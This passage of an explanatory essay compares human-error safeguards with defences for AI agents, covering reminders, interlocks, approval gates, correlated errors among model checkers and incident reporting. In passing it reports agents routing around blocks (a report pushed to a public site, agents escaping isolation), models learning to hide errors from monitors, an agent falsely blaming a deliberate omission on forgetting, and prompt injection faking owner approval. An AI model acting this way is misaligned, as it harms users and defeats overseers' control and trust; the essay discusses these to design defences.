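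The content of the clutter seems to matter as well as its length. Gamage tested two other models, comparing the cloud tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length. The neutral text had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B and accounted for about 38 per cent of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cloud tools were relevant to the agent's job of investigating a faulty web application, so they may have distracted it more. An overheard conversation about the patient might likewise distract a nurse more than the hum of a fan.

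Reducing distractions also works well for AI, and in one respect it should be easier. A hospital cannot stop every phone from ringing, but a developer can give an agent only the tools it needs and start a separate session for each unrelated task. Each new session must include the rules that still apply. Otherwise the agent will lack them, just as it does when compaction drops them from its context.

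### Which human causes have AI counterparts

Whether a defence carries over depends partly on whether the cause does.

| Cause of human lapses | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Interruptions and competing tasks | Strong. Models drop rules and miss reminders more often when a message contains extra work or follows a long detour. |
| Delay between intention and action | Strong, although the amount of text matters more than the time or the number of turns. |
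| Routine and habit | Strong. Models fall back on familiar answers and formats. |
| Fatigue | None of the human kind, although a long session can look like it. |

Fatigue is the clearest difference between people and AI agents. A tired nurse is still tired when she moves to the next patient, but an agent starts every session in the same state. Limiting an agent's total working hours would therefore be pointless, though limiting the length of each session could help.

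In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) think the differences go much further. People's errors cluster at the edge of their knowledge and get worse with tiredness and distraction. AI errors, they argue, come at seemingly random times, do not cluster around particular topics, and occur without any admission of ignorance. If so, defences designed for people would often be in the wrong place, because nobody could predict where the next error would occur.

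Newer evidence does not support the claim about randomness, at least for lapses. Failures to follow a rule cluster in long sessions, around requests that share no words with the rule, and where the rule goes against a strong habit, so a developer can know where to put a reminder. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that models seem to get distracted in the middle of long documents, and say that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks.

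A person who has lost their place in a task may stop and look for it, and someone standing in front of an open refrigerator knows that he has forgotten something. But a model that has dropped a rule usually carries on without any sign of doubt, so it is unlikely to ask for a reminder. AI systems therefore need reminders that arrive without being requested.

### Steps that nobody foresaw

A checklist covers only the problems its writer thought of. The operators at Three Mile Island were looking for a procedure that did not exist, and a longer list of known faults would not have supplied it. In the warfarin case, "check painkillers against blood thinners" on a medical assistant's list would probably prevent the recommendation of ibuprofen, but it would not help a patient whose antibiotic interacts with a heart drug. A broader item, such as "check every recommendation against the patient's other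 drugs", covers more cases but gives the model less help in recalling a particular fact.

The same limit applies to the software that selects reminders. When another model reworded the simulated user's requests, the software in Zhang and colleagues' experiment still identified the right step about 98 per cent of the time. But it had to do this many times in each project, and the success rate of agents given direct instructions fell from 92 to 58 per cent. In a typical failure, the software told the agent that a step was already complete when it wasn't, so the agent left it out. A wrong reminder can cause the omission it was meant to prevent. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before.

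People tend to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an alert that matters.

Warning an AI agent about every risk has drawbacks, even though the agent does not get annoyed. In TriggerBench, telling a model to be extremely vigilant made it interrupt users who needed no reminder. Every warning also adds text to the context window, and a long list of rules that don't apply may have the same effect as Gamage's unneeded tools. None of these experiments tested whether an agent starts to disregard reminders after hundreds of false ones in the same session. Until somebody tests this, developers would be wise to follow Reason's advice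 for people and use a few specific reminders at the steps where an omission would do the most harm.

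## Do interlocks, second checks and incident reporting work for AI systems?

Reminders reduce lapses but do not eliminate them, so hospitals and airlines also need defences that still work when somebody forgets. An interlock can make the unsafe step impossible, a second person can check the work, and a reporting system can help others learn from the error. Interlocks work well for AI agents too, if they are outside the model. A second check by a similar model catches fewer errors than one might expect. Incident reporting for AI has barely begun.

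### The Swiss cheese model

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an alarm, a procedure or an attentive nurse, and each has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice blocks the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

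The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. **Active failures** are the slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. **Latent conditions** are weaknesses, such as understaffing or an alarm that staff cannot trust, that come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. Reason says that the exact form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but that an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before anyone gets hurt.

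In the case of the deleted inbox, at least two latent conditions existed before the agent did anything wrong. The agent had permission to delete mail, and its owner had no way to stop it from her phone. Changing either would have limited the damage, whichever type of error the agent made.

Reason argues that "we cannot change the human condition", so organisations should change the conditions in which people work. This argument seems weaker for AI because developers can retrain a model, but the history of software gives reason to be cautious about relying on such repairs. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) studied a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer fixed software flaws one at a time as they were discovered, but the machine remained unsafe. Leveson and Turner conclude that complex software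 will always have another bug. Language models are even harder to repair this way because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code.

### Interlocks in medicine

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a circuit to the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that this protects patients from many hardware and software faults.

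Hospital gas cylinders have a simpler interlock. Each type of cylinder has its own pattern of holes, which fits only a regulator with matching pins. In *Thin Air*, an article on the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, a doctor recalls asking for oxygen for a critically ill patient. The nurse complained that the regulator would not fit, and the cylinder turned out to hold carbon dioxide. But the pin system has failed to prevent injuries many times, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *When Medical Equipment Standards Fail to Protect Patients*.

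Software can also block an unsafe step. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a user can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, from a hard stop, which blocks an order unless the user takes a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. In 2006 and 2007, two Philadelphia hospitals tested a nearly hard stop on clinicians who ordered warfarin with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group.

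The interlock also did some harm. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none suffered lasting consequences. The hospitals later had a pharmacist call whenever somebody ordered both drugs.

### Limits outside the model

The equivalent of an interlock for an AI agent is software that blocks certain actions and that the agent cannot change. For example, a user could give an email agent an access key that lets it read and label messages but not delete them. The mail server would then refuse any request to delete a message, whether it resulted from a lapse, a mistake or a violation, so nobody would have to classify the failure first. The limit also works equally well throughout a long session.

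An **approval gate** is a looser version for actions that are sometimes appropriate. The software holds the action until a person agrees to it.

Strict limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Limits also block some useful work, such as clearing an inbox when the agent cannot delete mail.

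An agent may also try another route when it is blocked, whereas the nurse with the wrong cylinder stopped and asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another safeguard stopped the attempt. A limit on where the data can go, rather than on one tool, would cover this case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise got around the limits meant to isolate them.

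In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often replaces hardware interlocks or controls the ones that remain. Most limits on AI agents are software from the start, so an agent that can edit its own permission settings has no real interlock.

### Approvals given without reading

An approval gate works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests were probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

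Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The participants were not working on their own code, so people with more to lose might be more careful. Still, the decline fits research on doctors, who override most drug alerts.

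Anthropic's solution is a classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse in long sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for several subscription plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

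Business customers who used this mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes, although the users who chose it may have differed in other ways. Anthropic sells the product and ran many of the tests itself. It acknowledges that the classifier does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

The figures suggest that developers should ask for approval less often, and only for actions that nobody can undo. Users may also pay more attention if they see a whole plan instead of one command at a time.

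### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 1 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same fault is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause they share, such as an error in the manual that both use. The chance that both miss the fault is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 0.11 per cent

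That is roughly eleven times worse. Almost all of the 0.108 per cent comes from the first term, which represents the shared cause. A third checker who relied on the same manual would lower the rate only to 0.100 per cent, so correcting the manual would be better. When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Anthropic's experiment is a rough test of whether people and classifiers make errors independently. The classifier missed the dangerous command in 116 of the 1,053 cases, and the testers refused it in only 6 of those (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the cases where the classifier blocked it. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

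### How often models make the same error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

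Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Agreement still matters, because a checker that works out its own answer will accept an error if it makes the same one. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two models' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err on the same questions. It averaged 0.39. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

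effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

If two checkers each missed 1 per cent of faults and their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's models, about 0.4 per cent of faults would get past both, 40 times the rate for independent checkers. This estimate may be too high, because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions, and errors may be less correlated when they are rare.

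Kohli gives human annotators an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, so their errors seem to overlap less. But the comparison favours people. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 annotators chose, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Human experts make the same errors as one another. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of those cases, compared with an expected 115 if the failures had been independent. The paper traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous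 parts of the specification, which are latent conditions in Reason's terms.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined three programs and took the majority answer, which cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. But voting does not always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

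Checkers that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a checker that examines each step of an argument with two that judge the whole solution. At least one of the three erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. The sample is small, and someone would still have to decide which checker to believe when they disagreed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that combining two kinds of review caught more planted errors than repeating one kind.

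### Two copies and two pilots

Two airline pilots aren't fully independent either, because they have similar training, follow the same procedures and deal with the same events. At Detroit, the same change of runway disrupted both pilots. But pilots differ in experience and alertness, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

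A second copy of the model can still help catch lapses if it gets a different question. In the warfarin case, a copy asked only to look for drug interactions would get the question that the model could answer correctly. A copy that sees the user's original instructions and the proposed action, but not the long conversation between them, has less to distract it.

If the model never learned about the interaction, all its copies will probably miss it. Copies are therefore probably better at catching lapses than knowledge-based mistakes. They may also be poor at catching violations, because a copy may be just as willing to break the rule. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents joined in.

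### Reporting without blame

Aircraft accidents are rare, and they lead to exhaustive investigations and public reports (Helmreich, 2000, *On error management*). Airlines can learn more often from errors that did no harm, but only if pilots admit to them. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional breaches that pilots report promptly.

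Reason argues that people report errors only if they trust the organisation, and that this trust requires a **just culture**, a shared understanding of which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. He cites a finding that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. The safety engineer David Marx developed a widely used version of just culture in which managers console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who has developed a risky habit, and discipline someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

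The three responses need different equivalents for AI. A developer can respond to an honest error by changing the conditions that led to it, such as the way compaction handles standing instructions. A risky habit, such as taking shortcuts to raise a score, may need changes to training. Discipline has no clear equivalent, because a developer cannot deter one copy by punishing another, but the developer can restrict what the model may do or withdraw it from use.

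### Retraining every copy

Retraining a model can correct an error in every copy the developer updates, whereas a nurse who learns from an error cannot pass the lesson directly to every other nurse. However, a harmful change spreads just as widely, so retraining can itself become a common cause of failure. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the new version on past failures and releasing it to a small group of users first.

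People who fear punishment may hide their errors. Training could teach a model to hide errors even if the model fears nothing. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects an error. Then

average penalty = error rate × detection rate × size of penalty

Halving the detection rate lowers the penalty as much as halving the error rate. If the monitor relies on the agent's own summary of its work, an agent that leaves a deleted file out of the summary will score better than one that mentions it.

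Shah and colleagues share METR's concern that training on a monitor's findings could teach a model to hide bad behaviour. They offer this as a caution, not an experimental result, and they are writing about misalignment. But the same concern applies to lapses, since training can favour an incomplete summary whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

One possible remedy, taken from aviation, is to reduce or waive the penalty when the agent reports its own error. The developer would have to make sure the agent did not learn to break rules and then confess. The developer could also keep one monitor out of training and use it to check whether errors had really become less common.

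### California's reporting scheme

In 2026, California was running an official reporting scheme for serious AI incidents. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised summaries each year.

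The reporting threshold is high. The National Law Review lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls. Neither the deleted inbox nor a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught would qualify.

Unlike the confidential American aviation scheme, which protects pilots who report incidents, this scheme penalises developers who fail to report them. It also leaves out most of the minor incidents and near misses that Reason considers essential for finding recurrent error traps. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database include some of these, but they may rely on a user's account in the news.

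Near misses should be easier to collect for AI in one respect, because software can record them without anyone having to confess. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 included an action that the classifier blocked. Some of these blocks were probably false alarms, but others would show where agents tend to go wrong. Developers would still need to share what they find. With the Therac-25, users found the problems and pressed a slow manufacturer to act.

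### When a lapse is deliberate or induced

Shah and colleagues claim that standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, but this applies only when there is no adversary. The evidence above makes the claim more convincing for interlocks than for second checks, because copies of a model share more of their errors than two people usually do. It is also hard to tell whether the no-adversary condition holds, because a failure that looks like a lapse may have a deliberate cause.

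*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's model emphasises randomness over deliberate action. An attacker can search for a path through all the holes instead of waiting for them to line up. The calculation for two checkers then no longer applies, because an attacker who finds an unusual command that both miss can use it every time.

In prompt injection, a common attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Hidden text could tell an email agent that the owner has already approved a deletion. To the owner, it would look as if the agent had forgotten the rule to get approval before deleting. Repeating the rule might not help, since the agent would treat the false approval as real.

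In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the classifier on. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.8 per cent succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. The testers had developed these attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could adapt after each failure.

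The model could also be the adversary. A coding agent might leave out a security test on purpose and falsely claim in its incident report that it forgot. A copy of the agent that checked the work might approve it. Software that blocks the code's release until the test has passed would work whether the omission was accidental or deliberate, as long as the agent could not alter the test or the software.

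Building every safeguard to withstand an adversary would be expensive, and strict limits can themselves cause harm, as when they delayed treatments in Philadelphia. A developer can reasonably use lighter checks for actions that are easy to undo and learn from the errors that get through. Limits on permanent deletion or the release of a dangerous drug should hold whether the failure is accidental or deliberate.
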